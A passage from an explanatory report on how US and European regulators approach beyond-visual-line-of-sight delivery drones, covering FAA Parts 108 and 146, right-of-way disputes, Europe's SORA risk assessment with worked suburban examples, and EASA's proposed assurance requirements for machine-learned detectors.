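Whether a detector passes could depend on the mix of conditions in the test encounters. For example, a camera-based detector might have a risk ratio of 0.15 in clear air and 0.75 in haze. If 10 per cent of the test encounters were in haze, its overall ratio would be 0.21 and it would pass. On a route where 40 per cent of encounters were in haze, its ratio would be 0.39, well over the limit. A good standard would therefore specify the mix of conditions or require a detector to pass separately in each.

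The FAA should also keep some of the test recordings secret. A manufacturer that can see the whole test can train its network on it, even by accident, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how well the detector handles new aircraft or weather. The FAA or an independent laboratory could run the detector on the secret recordings. This would cost little compared with test flights, and the manufacturer would not have to reveal how the network works.

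Many of the necessary standards are still missing. NBAA warns that the proposal relies on some that "do not yet exist" and asks the FAA to explain what would make a standard acceptable. NBAA would rather keep an existing approval process, Criteria for Making Decisions. It also says that some drones already flying under waivers and exemptions would need expensive new hardware to qualify for airworthiness acceptance. Alex Norman, a head of global flight operations, asked in Aerospace America what equipment the rule would require companies to use to avoid other aircraft.

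Declarations do have a strong practical advantage because, with an accepted standard, manufacturers could start testing without waiting for the FAA to write criteria for each design. The FAA took four years to certify the Matternet M2, and several larger companies never finished the process. But manufacturers would gain little if the standards themselves took years to write.

### What the proposal asks of learned software

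The FAA describes its proposed rules as "performance-based", meaning they specify what a drone must achieve and leave the method to the manufacturer. A manufacturer could meet a detection requirement with a learned detector, a radar or both. Amazon supports this approach and suggests approving any detection system whose maker can show that it detects aircraft better than a human does.

The proposal's opening list of nearly 100 frequently used abbreviations includes neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning. This is only weak evidence of the FAA's attention to the subject, because a long document can discuss machine learning without abbreviating it. The requirements that commenters have focused on, such as stable flight and avoiding other aircraft, concern the drone's behaviour and would apply equally to learned and conventional software.

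The requirement to detect non-cooperative aircraft is the most likely to involve a learned component. It would apply over Category 5 areas and in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports. CSIS notes that the proposal has no such requirement elsewhere.

### Traffic data under Part 146

A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate the companies that supply operators with traffic data. The FAA calls them "automated data service providers". Their main job would be to keep drones away from each other.

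Before a flight, the operator would submit a plan consisting of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. The provider would compare the plan with those of other operators. If two drones planned to cross a park at the same height, one between 10:02 and 10:04 and the other between 10:03 and 10:05, their plans would overlap for a minute, and one operator would have to change its route or wait. During the flight, the provider would check that each drone kept to its plan. Ordinary code can do both checks well because they involve comparing positions and times.

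The traffic management service would have only the plans and positions sent to it, so it would not detect a crop sprayer without a transmitter, or a crane like the one in Tolleson unless someone had reported it. Amazon argues that the FAA should require traffic management only where drone traffic is most complex, and that traffic management cannot replace detecting crewed aircraft.

Part 146 would have three levels of service. Level 1 services would support Part 108 flights without helping the operator get relief from any rule. At Level 2, the operator would rely on the service to get such relief, so an error would matter more. Level 3 would cover services for flights outside Part 108. An operator could also provide its own services.

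Ambrose notes in *Rulemaking Watch* that these companies may eventually sell detect-and-avoid services too, although the standards for those services are still undefined. For example, a provider could run a learned detector on cameras around a city and send the results to several drone companies. A bad update to the detector would then affect all the provider's customers, and checking only the drones would not reveal the fault.

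### Who gives way

Drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Part 108 would change this for many flights at low altitude. In a follow-up notice, also titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the FAA explained that drones would generally have priority unless the crewed aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative;
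- in Class B or C airspace;
- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- over a Category 5 area.

Under the proposed rule, a helicopter flying low over farmland without an ADS-B transmitter or an approved alternative would have to give way to a delivery drone. The approved alternatives would be small, portable transmitters called "electronic conspicuity" devices.

Drones would have even broader priority in "shielded areas", within 50 feet of power lines, bridges and similar structures. The FAA assumed that crewed aircraft rarely fly there. *Part 108*, by the helicopter trade group VAI, challenges this assumption. A small sample of the group's members fly more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures.

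Pilots can give way only to drones they can see. From 2,000 feet away, a drone one metre wide looks about the size of a one-centimetre button at six metres. If a light aircraft at 120 mph and a drone at 60 mph are flying straight at each other, they will meet in less than eight seconds from that distance. The drone will also appear almost still in the windscreen, which makes it harder to notice. If neither the pilot nor the drone detects the other, the priority rule will not prevent a collision, though it may settle who was at fault.

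The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) had already criticised the advisory committee's plan for its "unsafe and unfeasible reliance on electronic conspicuity" (AOPA, 2025). AOPA wants to keep the traditional system of giving priority according to how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect every aircraft. Groups representing firefighting, agricultural and medical pilots share its concerns, as do balloonists and parachutists. Ambrose reports that many balloons, paragliders and ultralights cannot practically carry ADS-B equipment or dodge a drone at short notice.

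The Experimental Aircraft Association also opposes the change in priority, but it told General Aviation News (2025) that it liked two other parts of the proposal. The rule would not give drones their own airspace, and it might let pilots who cannot easily install ADS-B use a portable transmitter.

The drone industry is divided over when drones should give way to crewed aircraft. Many operators told the FAA that they would have less need for expensive onboard detectors if drones had priority over aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, would let crewed aircraft below 500 feet keep their priority only if they broadcast. The Commercial Drone Alliance, another trade group, would require all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast and drones to give way to them.

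Amazon also wants all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast, but it insists that drones detect the ones that don't. It left the Alliance over this disagreement. Wing opposes a general requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, saying the equipment would add weight and complexity without enough safety benefit in every use. Each company is asking for a rule that suits the drones it already has. Amazon has built a vision system to find aircraft that don't broadcast, while Wing describes monitoring ADS-B broadcasts on its flights around Dallas. Amazon says its system has been "proven to detect all types of aircraft", but it has not published a miss rate.

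### Broadcasting, detecting or both

For a rough calculation, suppose that 100 encounters would lead to near collisions if drones made no attempt to avoid other aircraft, and that 30 of these involve non-cooperative aircraft, in line with Zipline's estimate for small private planes. Assume that drones avoid every aircraft that broadcasts and that pilots of non-cooperative aircraft never see the drone. Assume also that a detector for non-cooperative aircraft just meets ASTM's limit of 0.30, and that a broadcasting requirement would put working transmitters in 95 per cent of crewed aircraft.

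| Position | Drones detect silent aircraft | Crewed aircraft must broadcast | Near collisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA proposal, outside the special areas | Not required | No | 30 |
| AOPA | Required | No | 9 |
| Commercial Drone Alliance | Not the main protection | Yes | 5 |
| Amazon | Required | Yes | 1.5 |

On these assumptions, broadcasting alone is better than detection alone only if fewer than 9 per cent of aircraft do not broadcast. The Alliance's position therefore depends on nearly every pilot carrying a working transmitter, while AOPA's depends on detectors performing as well as the ASTM limit requires. With a risk ratio of 0.60 instead of 0.30, detection alone would leave 18 near collisions. Using both methods is safest but costs the most.

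Transmitters can also fail without warning, in which case a pilot who expects drones to give way may have lost both priority and visibility. The FAA asked about this problem in January 2026, when it reopened the comment period for two weeks. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments it had received discussed the right-of-way proposal. All seven of its new questions concerned how crewed aircraft could make themselves electronically visible, including which devices exist and how soon others could reach the market. None concerned how well a drone's own detector should work. The agency had earlier considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost to pilots. Its new questions suggest that it was reconsidering some form of broadcasting requirement.

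The outcome will largely determine whether drones need learned perception to avoid aircraft safely. Under the FAA's proposal, a drone outside the special areas could rely on a radio receiver and ordinary code. Its operator could choose to add a learned detector, but the FAA would have little reason under the rule to set a pass mark for it. The same would be true almost everywhere under the Alliance's approach if all crewed aircraft broadcast their positions.

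AOPA's approach would require operators to detect silent aircraft on every flight. They could still avoid machine learning by using ground radar, as UPS does, but each radar covers only a limited area. Zipline's onboard system and the one Amazon describes for the MK30 both rely on learned components. A company that wanted to cover whole suburbs without installing radars would probably need a similar system, and the FAA would then need a good way to measure how often it fails.

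Neither approach is aimed at obstacles such as the crane and the cables that the MK30 hit. Amazon says onboard detection also helps drones avoid birds and kites. Even if every crewed aircraft carried a transmitter, a drone would still need some way to detect obstacles and find clear ground, and Amazon's method involves machine learning.

CSIS criticises the FAA for using population to decide where drones must detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Population affects how much harm a falling drone could do, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are flying in an area. A crop sprayer may fly at a drone's height over nearly empty farmland, where the proposal would not require this detection. CSIS would require it wherever there is a meaningful chance of meeting such an aircraft. This is a better approach, although the FAA would need better records of low-altitude traffic to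 apply it.

CSIS also calls Part 108 an "early test" of whether the United States can regulate autonomous systems that share infrastructure with the public on a large scale. That description is useful because the rule has to divide responsibility among manufacturers, operators, data providers and people who never chose to deal with drones. Part 108 is a weaker test of whether regulators can judge machine learning, because the FAA could adopt a final rule that lets most drones avoid other aircraft without using machine learning.

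### The rule in December 2026

The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. It was still there on 8 December, the day after the legal deadline passed, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA had also published the original proposal nearly 11 months late.

The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a drone trade group, urged the government to publish Parts 108 and 146 and to give companies with existing waivers a way to move to the new system. AOPA wanted the FAA to publish a revised proposal for comment before finishing the rule, which would delay it.

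Ambrose expected the final rule to include some electronic conspicuity requirement for drones and to restore priority for crewed aircraft, at least where they share low-altitude airspace with drones. She thought the FAA might finish the rule in 2026 or early 2027, but that late 2027 was a more cautious estimate. The agency expects deliveries under the rule to begin one to two years after issuing it, so the cautious estimate would put the first deliveries between late 2028 and late 2029.

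## Europe's risk assessment for drone operations

While American companies wait for Part 108, national authorities in Europe already approve BVLOS deliveries using a general method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator assesses how much harm a flight could do to people on the ground and in other aircraft, then uses published tables to find the requirements it must meet. For more dangerous flights, the operator must prove more, and the regulator accepts fewer of its claims without evidence.

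The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories:

- "Open" flights need no permission in advance. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay below 120 metres and, with few exceptions, remain in its pilot's sight.
- "Specific" flights carry more risk. The operator normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority and has to submit a risk assessment to get it.
- "Certified" flights are the most dangerous, such as those with passengers on board. The rules resemble those for conventional aircraft.

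Deliveries usually fall in the specific category. The drone flies out of its pilot's sight, which rules out the open category, and groceries or takeaway food are not hazardous enough to require the certified category.

JARUS, an international group of regulators, wrote SORA. The revision history in its *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) shows that the group rebuilt the ground risk table on a quantitative model. EASA adopted version 2.5 for the EU in September 2025, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

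### From risk to duties in ten steps

SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, it is fewer than one per 10 million hours where pilots mainly look out for each other, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA chose these values so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

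The operator goes through ten steps:

1. Describe the operation, including the area, the drone, the crew and the emergency procedures.
2. Find the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below.
3. Lower that class with mitigations, such as a parachute. A final class above 7 is outside SORA and belongs in the certified category.
4. Find the air risk class, from a (almost no other aircraft) to d (busy airspace).
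5. Lower that class, if possible, by showing that local traffic is lighter than the class assumes.
6. Look up how well the drone must detect and avoid other aircraft.
7. Combine the two classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI.
8. Find out how reliably the drone must stay inside its permitted area, which SORA calls containment.
9. Look up what the SAIL requires for 17 safety objectives, which cover the company, its crew, maintenance and the drone's design.
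10. Assemble the evidence for the national authority.

The higher the SAIL, the less often the operator may lose control of the drone. EASA's figures imply a limit of about once in 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III, once in 10,000 at SAIL IV and once in 100,000 at SAIL V.

SORA grades each mitigation and safety objective on integrity and assurance. Integrity is how much the measure reduces the risk, and assurance is how well the applicant has proved that it does. In general, low assurance means that the applicant declares the requirement met, medium means that the applicant has evidence, and high means that the authority or a body it appoints has verified the claim. The overall grade is the lower of the two, so an excellent parachute still gets a low grade if the only support for it is its manufacturer's claim.

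### One suburban delivery

Take a drone that is 1.5 metres across, weighs 20 kg and has a top speed of 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h). It delivers groceries at heights of up to 120 metres, in uncontrolled airspace over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. This is the part of EASA's ground risk table that matters:

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m wide and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m wide and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m wide and 75 m/s |
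|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The drone is too wide and too fast for the first column, so its ground risk class is 6. The operator must base this class on the most crowded part of the area, including a buffer on each side of the route. In the simplest method, the buffer is as wide as the drone's maximum flight height, here 120 metres.

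The operator can subtract one point for sheltering, because people spend at most about 10 per cent of their time outdoors and a light drone is unlikely to go through a roof. For a drone under 25 kg over a built-up area, a declaration is enough. The final ground risk class for the 20 kg drone is 5. Amazon's MK30 weighs up to 83 pounds (38 kg), so its operator would need supporting evidence to claim the sheltering point.

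The air risk tables are in EASA's consolidated rules of July 2024, since the 2025 amendment did not replace them. Uncontrolled airspace below 150 metres is class b over the countryside and class c over a built-up area, so the suburb is class c. The two classes meet in this table:

| Air risk class | Ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
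|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | SAIL I | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
| b | SAIL II | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
| c | SAIL IV | SAIL IV | SAIL IV | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
| d | SAIL VI | SAIL VI | SAIL VI | SAIL VI | SAIL VI | SAIL VI |

The delivery is rated SAIL IV. The required level of containment depends on how many people are within the distance the drone could cover in three minutes at top speed, which is just over 5 km. If the average population density in that area is below 50,000 people per square kilometre, and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km, the lowest level is enough.

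The safety objectives are stricter. EASA must examine the design and issue a "design verification report", a more limited approval than a type certificate. Safety-critical components must meet an airworthiness standard, and the company needs an operator certificate.

### Changing one input

Small changes can alter these duties a great deal or not at all:

| Change to the example | Ground class | Air class | SAIL | Proof of the design |
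|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | c | IV | EASA verification report |
| 6,000 people per square kilometre | 6 | c | V | EASA type certificate |
| No credit for sheltering | 6 | c | V | EASA type certificate |
| Parachute | 4 | c | IV | EASA verification report |
| Evidence of light air traffic | 5 | b | IV | EASA verification report |
| Parachute and light air traffic | 4 | b | III | Designer's statement |

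A delivery over a denser suburb would require a type certificate, the approval that took Matternet four years to get in the United States. Without the sheltering declaration, which takes the operator almost no effort, the original delivery would need one too.

The parachute makes a crash less deadly, but it does not lower the SAIL by itself, because flights in class c airspace are always at SAIL IV or above. To get a lower SAIL, the operator must also persuade the authority that the suburb has as little air traffic as the countryside. The requirements then drop sharply. The authority can accept the designer's own statement that the drone complies, and it audits the company instead of requiring an operator certificate.

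A parachute is worth one point only if the designer has evidence that it cuts the risk to people by about 90 per cent, and if no single failure can both bring down the drone and disable the parachute. Wind may carry a drone farther when it descends under a parachute, so the operator must recalculate the buffer. A parachute that cuts the risk by 99 per cent and opens automatically is worth two points, but EASA must verify it whatever the SAIL.

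### What SORA requires of detect and avoid

Every air risk class except class a sets a highest acceptable risk ratio, which compares the danger with the avoidance system to the danger without it.

| Air risk class | Highest risk ratio | Aircraft to detect | System may fail | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.66 | About 50 per cent | Once in 100 hours | Operator's declaration |
| c | 0.33 | About 90 per cent | Once in 1,000 hours | Operator's evidence |
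| d | 0.10 | As in RTCA or similar standards | Once in 100,000 hours | Check by a competent third party |

The class c limit is close to ASTM's limit of 0.30 for near collisions with non-cooperative aircraft, while the class b limit is more than twice ASTM's. A drone that detects half of all aircraft meets the class b limit if it avoids 68 per cent of those it detects.

If 30 per cent of aircraft do not broadcast their position, as Zipline estimates for small private planes in the United States, a simple ADS-B receiver finds the other 70 per cent, which is enough for class b but not for class c. Adding a learned detector that finds two-thirds of the silent aircraft would bring the total to 90 per cent. The percentage applies to the whole mix of aircraft the drone is likely to meet, so, like an average risk ratio, it can conceal a failure to detect a rare type, though EASA tells operators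 to choose equipment that suits the local traffic.

For class b, EASA accepts that a drone can avoid other aircraft simply by descending within a minute to the height of the nearest trees or buildings, or to 60 feet (18 metres). This makes sense over fields, but over a suburb it takes the drone towards the kind of cables that the MK30 hit in Texas and Michigan. In Amazon's test in Oregon, an MK30 that descended to avoid another drone struck a cart.

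The operator can also use visual observers, as American companies did before their exemptions. If an observer can always see the drone and the sky around it, the operator does not have to meet these limits in any air risk class. EASA assumes that observers cannot detect aircraft beyond about 3.7 km. It does not ask how many they miss within that distance, so machines have to meet a numerical standard that nobody has shown people can meet.

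SORA also lacks an agreed procedure for measuring the risk ratio. One authority might accept a few hundred simulated encounters, while another might want flight tests with several types of aircraft.

### Where a learned component meets an outside check

The duties under Europe's risk assessment depend on how dangerous the operation is, and they are the same for learned and conventional software. EASA's work on machine learning is separate. For a learned component that affects safety in flight, the important boundary is between SAIL III and SAIL IV.

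Up to SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's statement about the drone, and in class b airspace the operator may declare that its detection system works well enough. A drone could therefore fly over a suburb and detect other aircraft with a neural network that only its designer and operator have tested. The authority can ask for the evidence but does not have to. At SAIL II, EASA adds a precaution for "novel or complex features" with which the designer has little experience, and a learned detector could easily qualify as novel. The designer must explain in writing how the system works and show that it limits the danger from probable failures.

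At SAIL IV, EASA itself examines the drone's design. Every flight in class c airspace is at this level or higher, so EASA will have checked any drone whose detector has to find 90 per cent of aircraft. That check should include the detector, because EASA counts the design of detect and avoid as part of what it must verify.

At SAIL V, the drone needs a type certificate. Developers must also follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. For a learned component, this raises the same traceability problem as DO-178C.

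Containment requirements can trigger the software standard earlier. At the medium and high containment levels, the standard applies to software whose errors could send the drone beyond its buffer. A designer can address this by fitting a run-time monitor, an independent system that ends the flight when the drone leaves its permitted area. Engineers can check the monitor by conventional methods even if a neural network steers the drone.

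SORA is less definite about software that looks for people on the ground. An operator can lower the ground risk class by one point if its crew watches most of the area below and steers the drone away from people. Cameras on the drone may help, and a learned detector would be an obvious way to find people in the images. EASA lets each national authority decide what proof is enough.

Stricter checks on detectors make sense in busier airspace because a failure there raises the risk of a collision more. If a detector that just meets the limit for its class stopped working completely, the risk would rise by about half in class b (1/0.66 ≈ 1.5), triple in class c, and become ten times as high in class d. But a declaration is weak evidence even for the modest benefit expected in class b. A small set of standard test encounters would cost a company little and expose a detector that barely works.

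### Manna and the right to approve its own flights

A company operating at SAIL IV needs a certificate, usually a light UAS (unmanned aircraft system) operator certificate, or LUC. Ireland issued its first to the delivery company Manna in May 2021, after trials in rural areas, according to the Irish Aviation Authority's *Aviation Regulator provides Irish drone industry with pathway to new markets* (2021). UCD's *Manna First to be Awarded a Light UAS Operator Certificate* describes a service that carries up to 3 kg of takeaway food, groceries or pharmacy goods to suburban homes.

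An LUC can let a company approve some of its own operations. The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Aviation Regulator Issues First BVLOS LUC* (2021) explains that the holder can fly without first submitting a declaration or getting an authorisation, and that every EU country recognises the certificate. The announcement was about another company, Skyports, whose LUC was the first from an EU regulator to cover BVLOS flights, so Manna's original certificate presumably did not cover them.

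A company whose LUC grants the right privileges can do the risk assessment itself and start flying in another suburb. Amazon, by contrast, needed the FAA to amend its operations specifications before it could deliver around Detroit. The European approach saves time, but the company has a financial interest in finding that the new suburb is safe enough. The authority has to rely on its earlier assessment of the company and on later inspections. The LUC covers only the company, so at SAIL IV the drone still needs EASA's report.

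Manna made more than 300,000 deliveries in Ireland before it announced in June 2026 that it would stop (sUAS News, *Manna Air Delivery Announces Strategic Pause of Delivery Operations*, 2026). If an average flight took six minutes, that is about 30,000 flight hours. If there was no loss of control in that time, those hours would be just enough to support the SAIL IV rate of one loss of control per 10,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence, provided the drone and its software had stayed the same.

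Manna stopped because of local opposition that had little to do with aviation safety. Councils refused permission to keep the hubs it had already set up, and residents objected to noise and loss of privacy, according to *Manna blames planning system setbacks* (Corry, 2026). The company blamed the lack of a national framework. By then it had invested close to €50 million in its Irish operation, according to The Irish Times' *Manna announces ‘strategic pause’ that grounds drone deliveries in Ireland* (2026). SORA excludes privacy and environmental protection, so a company can meet every safety requirement and still be refused permission for its hubs.

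### Britain's version

Britain adopted SORA 2.5 before the EU did. Its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) replaced its Operating Safety Case method with UK SORA on 23 April 2025, according to the CAA's *UK SORA-based Operational Authorisations*. The CAA wanted assessments to be more transparent and consistent, it explained in a letter published in sUAS News' *CAA UK SORA Update* (2025).

Under the UK CAA (2025) guidance, which has its own order of steps, the regulator makes a final decision on the SAIL at step 9, before the operator turns to the safety objectives and to detect and avoid. EASA only advises operators to get their authority's view at a similar stage. A firm early decision could save a company months of collecting evidence for the wrong level.

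Britain also certifies designs separately. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, an operator can rely on a drone that already has a "SAIL Mark" certificate from the CAA. FlightGlobal reports that AtkinsRéalis, an engineering company, can assess designs and make recommendations, and the CAA then decides whether to issue the certificate. Several operators could then use the same drone without each having to prove its design.

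Manna announced a British authorisation at SAIL III the day before its Irish pause (sUAS News, *Manna Secures SAIL III Operational Authorisation from UK Civil Aviation Authority*, 2026). If Britain uses the same SAIL table as the EU, the CAA must have accepted a final ground risk class of 4 and an air risk class of a or b. The suburban example reached those classes with a parachute and light air traffic.

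Amazon's trial service in Darlington is already delivering to customers, and the CAA originally capped its daily deliveries. That cap would not lower the risk assessed under SORA, because SORA's targets are rates per flight hour.

### Proportionate duties, wide classes and national differences

SORA's main strength is that it ties the effort needed for approval to the possible harm. Over farmland with 40 people per square kilometre, the drone in the example would start in ground risk class 4 and air risk class b, so it would be at SAIL III even without a parachute. A company can work out its SAIL before it applies, and can choose between a safer drone, a quieter route and stronger evidence. Under the American exemptions, by contrast, UPS had to negotiate a long list of conditions with the FAA.

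Europe's risk assessment puts a suburb with 501 people per square kilometre in the same class as one with 4,999, although a crash in the second is ten times as likely to hit someone. For drones up to 3 metres wide, it assumes that a crash strikes 65 square metres. If a tenth of residents are outdoors and the operator loses control once in 10,000 hours, the expected number of deaths per million flight hours is 0.3 in the first suburb and about 3 in the second, compared with a target of one. A 1.5-metre drone would probably strike a smaller area, so its true risk should be lower in both places.

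EASA lets operators replace the standard figure for the area a drone would hit in a crash with their own calculation, and provides an online tool for doing so. This helps a company whose drone is safer than the standard figure suggests, but companies have no reason to correct a figure that is too lenient.

A target per flight hour also allows more deaths as the industry grows. Amazon's goal of 500 million deliveries a year would take 125 million flight hours at 15 minutes each. If the service only just met SORA's target of one death per million flight hours, it would kill about 125 people on the ground every year. Regulators may accept that rate for a small service but want a stricter target for a very large one.

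National authorities also apply the method differently, partly because each can choose its own population map. EASA suggests a grid of 200-metre squares for flights below about 150 metres. An apartment complex with 240 residents would give one of these squares a density of 6,000 people per square kilometre, enough to move the example to SAIL V. On a map with one-kilometre squares, the square containing the same complex might average only 3,000, leaving the flight at SAIL IV. Maps based on census data can also show a busy shopping district as empty at noon, because they count people where they live. The FAA stopped basing its flight-hour tests on population density for a similar reason.

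Unmanned Airspace quotes EASA as saying that version 2.5 should increase harmonisation and "promote a level playing field". The older version had led to national variations. A document in the register of Transpordiamet, Estonia's transport authority, says the Dutch regulator wrote its own containment rule after finding that the European one required extra protection where the risk did not justify it. Version 2.5 should remove that difference, but some operators in Norway could be flying under the old version into 2028. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) allowed applications under version 2.0 until the end of March 2026, and Norwegian authorisations last two years.

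## What regulators ask of machine-learned components

EASA has been developing requirements for learned components separately from SORA. In November 2025 it published a draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out general specifications for what EASA calls "AI trustworthiness". These specifications are not yet linked to the rules for any particular kind of aircraft.

A series of EASA concept papers gives the detail behind the draft. Issue 02, published in March 2024, lists objectives for developers and possible ways to meet them. It is not binding, but EASA can refer to it when setting the requirements for an individual certification project.

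### Levels of AI and the reach of the proposal

EASA grades AI by how much authority people give it. The same network could therefore sit at several levels, as these drone examples show:

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information that does not feed into decisions | Software sorts old flight recordings |
| 1 | A person, with information or advice from AI | A learned detector puts an icon on the pilot's screen |
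| 2 | AI can act, but a person has full oversight and can override it | The drone turns away while its own pilot watches |
| 3A | AI has full authority, and a person monitors remotely | The drone turns away while one person monitors 20 drones |
| 3B | AI alone | The drone turns away with nobody on duty |

The NPA covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A learned detector that alerts a remote pilot would be covered. Amazon's and Zipline's drones, whose onboard software can choose an avoidance manoeuvre, look more like Level 3A, which the NPA leaves out.

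The boundary between Levels 2 and 3A depends on whether the person can intervene in time. A pilot with one drone and 20 seconds' warning probably can, but a pilot with 20 drones may be looking at a different one and respond too late. A company could give that pilot an override button and call the system Level 2. EASA could check the claim by measuring how often pilots in a simulator press the button in time.

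Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. Delivery drones do not fit that timetable, because American companies already fly drones that choose their own manoeuvres.

The NPA is also a response to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, including drone rules, on AI safety components. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links EASA's objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. A drone company would therefore deal with the Act mainly through aviation regulators.

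EASA clearly means to include drones in the new rules eventually, since its terms of reference list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected. Waller's examples of AI in aviation include detect and avoid, and spotting obstacles on a delivery pad.

The consultation on the NPA was due to last three months. EASA planned a second NPA in 2026 to write the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. In September, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific regulators a list of its recent work on AI. The list did not include the second NPA, but it included a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June. In that issue, EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments on it closed on 12 August.

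Issue 03 is more relevant to delivery drones than the NPA because it covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Neither document yet changes an operator's duties under SORA, because Issue 03 is guidance and the NPA is still a proposal. But EASA could ask for the evidence described in its concept papers when it examines a drone's design at SAIL IV.

### From the operating domain to the data

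EASA accepts that engineers cannot trace requirements into a neural network's weights, so it asks instead for "learning assurance", a planned series of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Ordinary methods still apply to the rest of the drone's software. For example, a company seeking approval for a camera and a network that detect light aircraft at 1,000 metres would need learning assurance for the network.

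The company first describes the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the drone will fly. It then writes a more detailed description for the network, adding properties of the camera image such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The network's domain can be narrower than the drone's. If the drone may fly in 3 km visibility but the network needs 5 km, the company must use another sensor or keep the drone on the ground when visibility is between the two. Some conditions also depend on others. A low sun, for example, matters mainly when the camera points towards it.

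The company then sets requirements for the data, including where the images come from, how people label them and how well they cover the operating domain. Labelling distant aircraft needs particular care, because if labellers overlook a Cessna eight pixels wide, training will teach the network to overlook it too.

EASA distinguishes between complete data, which covers every part of the operating domain, and representative data, which has the same mix of conditions as real flights. One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Five types of aircraft, six directions of approach, four backgrounds, four kinds of light and three levels of visibility make 1,440 boxes. Testing only 30 encounters in each box would require 43,200 encounters, or 172,800 if the boxes were also divided by four seasons.

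Representative data is easier to collect but contains few rare cases. If crop sprayers make up 2 per cent of traffic, a representative set of 3,000 encounters includes only 60 of them. The company would need to record more encounters with crop sprayers and weight the results so that the extra recordings did not distort the overall miss rate.

Counting boxes works only for conditions that somebody can list, and EASA concedes that nobody can list every background that might appear in an image. It suggests statistical tests that compare whole sets of images, but it also cites a research project, MLEAP, which found that judging whether data is complete usually takes extensive expert work. A regulator's confidence in the data will therefore depend partly on specialists' judgment.

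The company must divide its data into three sets. It uses one to adjust the weights, a second to compare versions of the model and a third for the final test. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two. For video, this rule is too weak if a data point means a single frame, because the network could then be tested on a frame taken a thirtieth of a second after one it trained on, and the two would be nearly identical. The company should keep all the frames from one flight in the same set.

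### Training and proof that the model generalises

Before training, the company records the network's design, the learning method and the measure of error that training will reduce. This measure affects safety because it determines how the network balances missed aircraft against false alarms. The company must also show that it can repeat the training with similar results. If two runs on the same data produce miss rates of 2 and 6 per cent, a good result from one run may be due to chance.

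The company must also confirm that the model cannot keep learning in service. EASA will not accept models that do.

The final test uses images that played no part in training. If the network fails, the company can add data and retrain it, but EASA warns that the old test set may then no longer be valid. Once engineers have used the network's failures on a test to improve it, a better score on that test partly reflects their knowledge of the test. A company that releases new software every few weeks might therefore need a new test set for each release.

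EASA also asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. One formula in the concept paper uses *n*, the number of training examples, and *d*, a measure of how many different patterns the type of model could fit. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is less than

√((*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

For a network with *d* of 1 million, 10 million training images and δ of 0.05, the bound on the gap between the training and in-service error rates is 0.55. A network that made errors on 1 per cent of its training images might make them on as many as 56 per cent in service, so the bound is useless. Reducing it to 0.01 would require about 124 billion training images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks.

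The alternative is a bound that is based on a separate test set and does not depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test encounters would put the measured miss rate within one percentage point of the true one, with 95 per cent confidence. A company could collect that many through simulation and staged flights. But both calculations assume that the examples have the same mix of conditions as the flights in service. For example, if the test set contains no balloons, the bound does not cover a route beside a balloon club.

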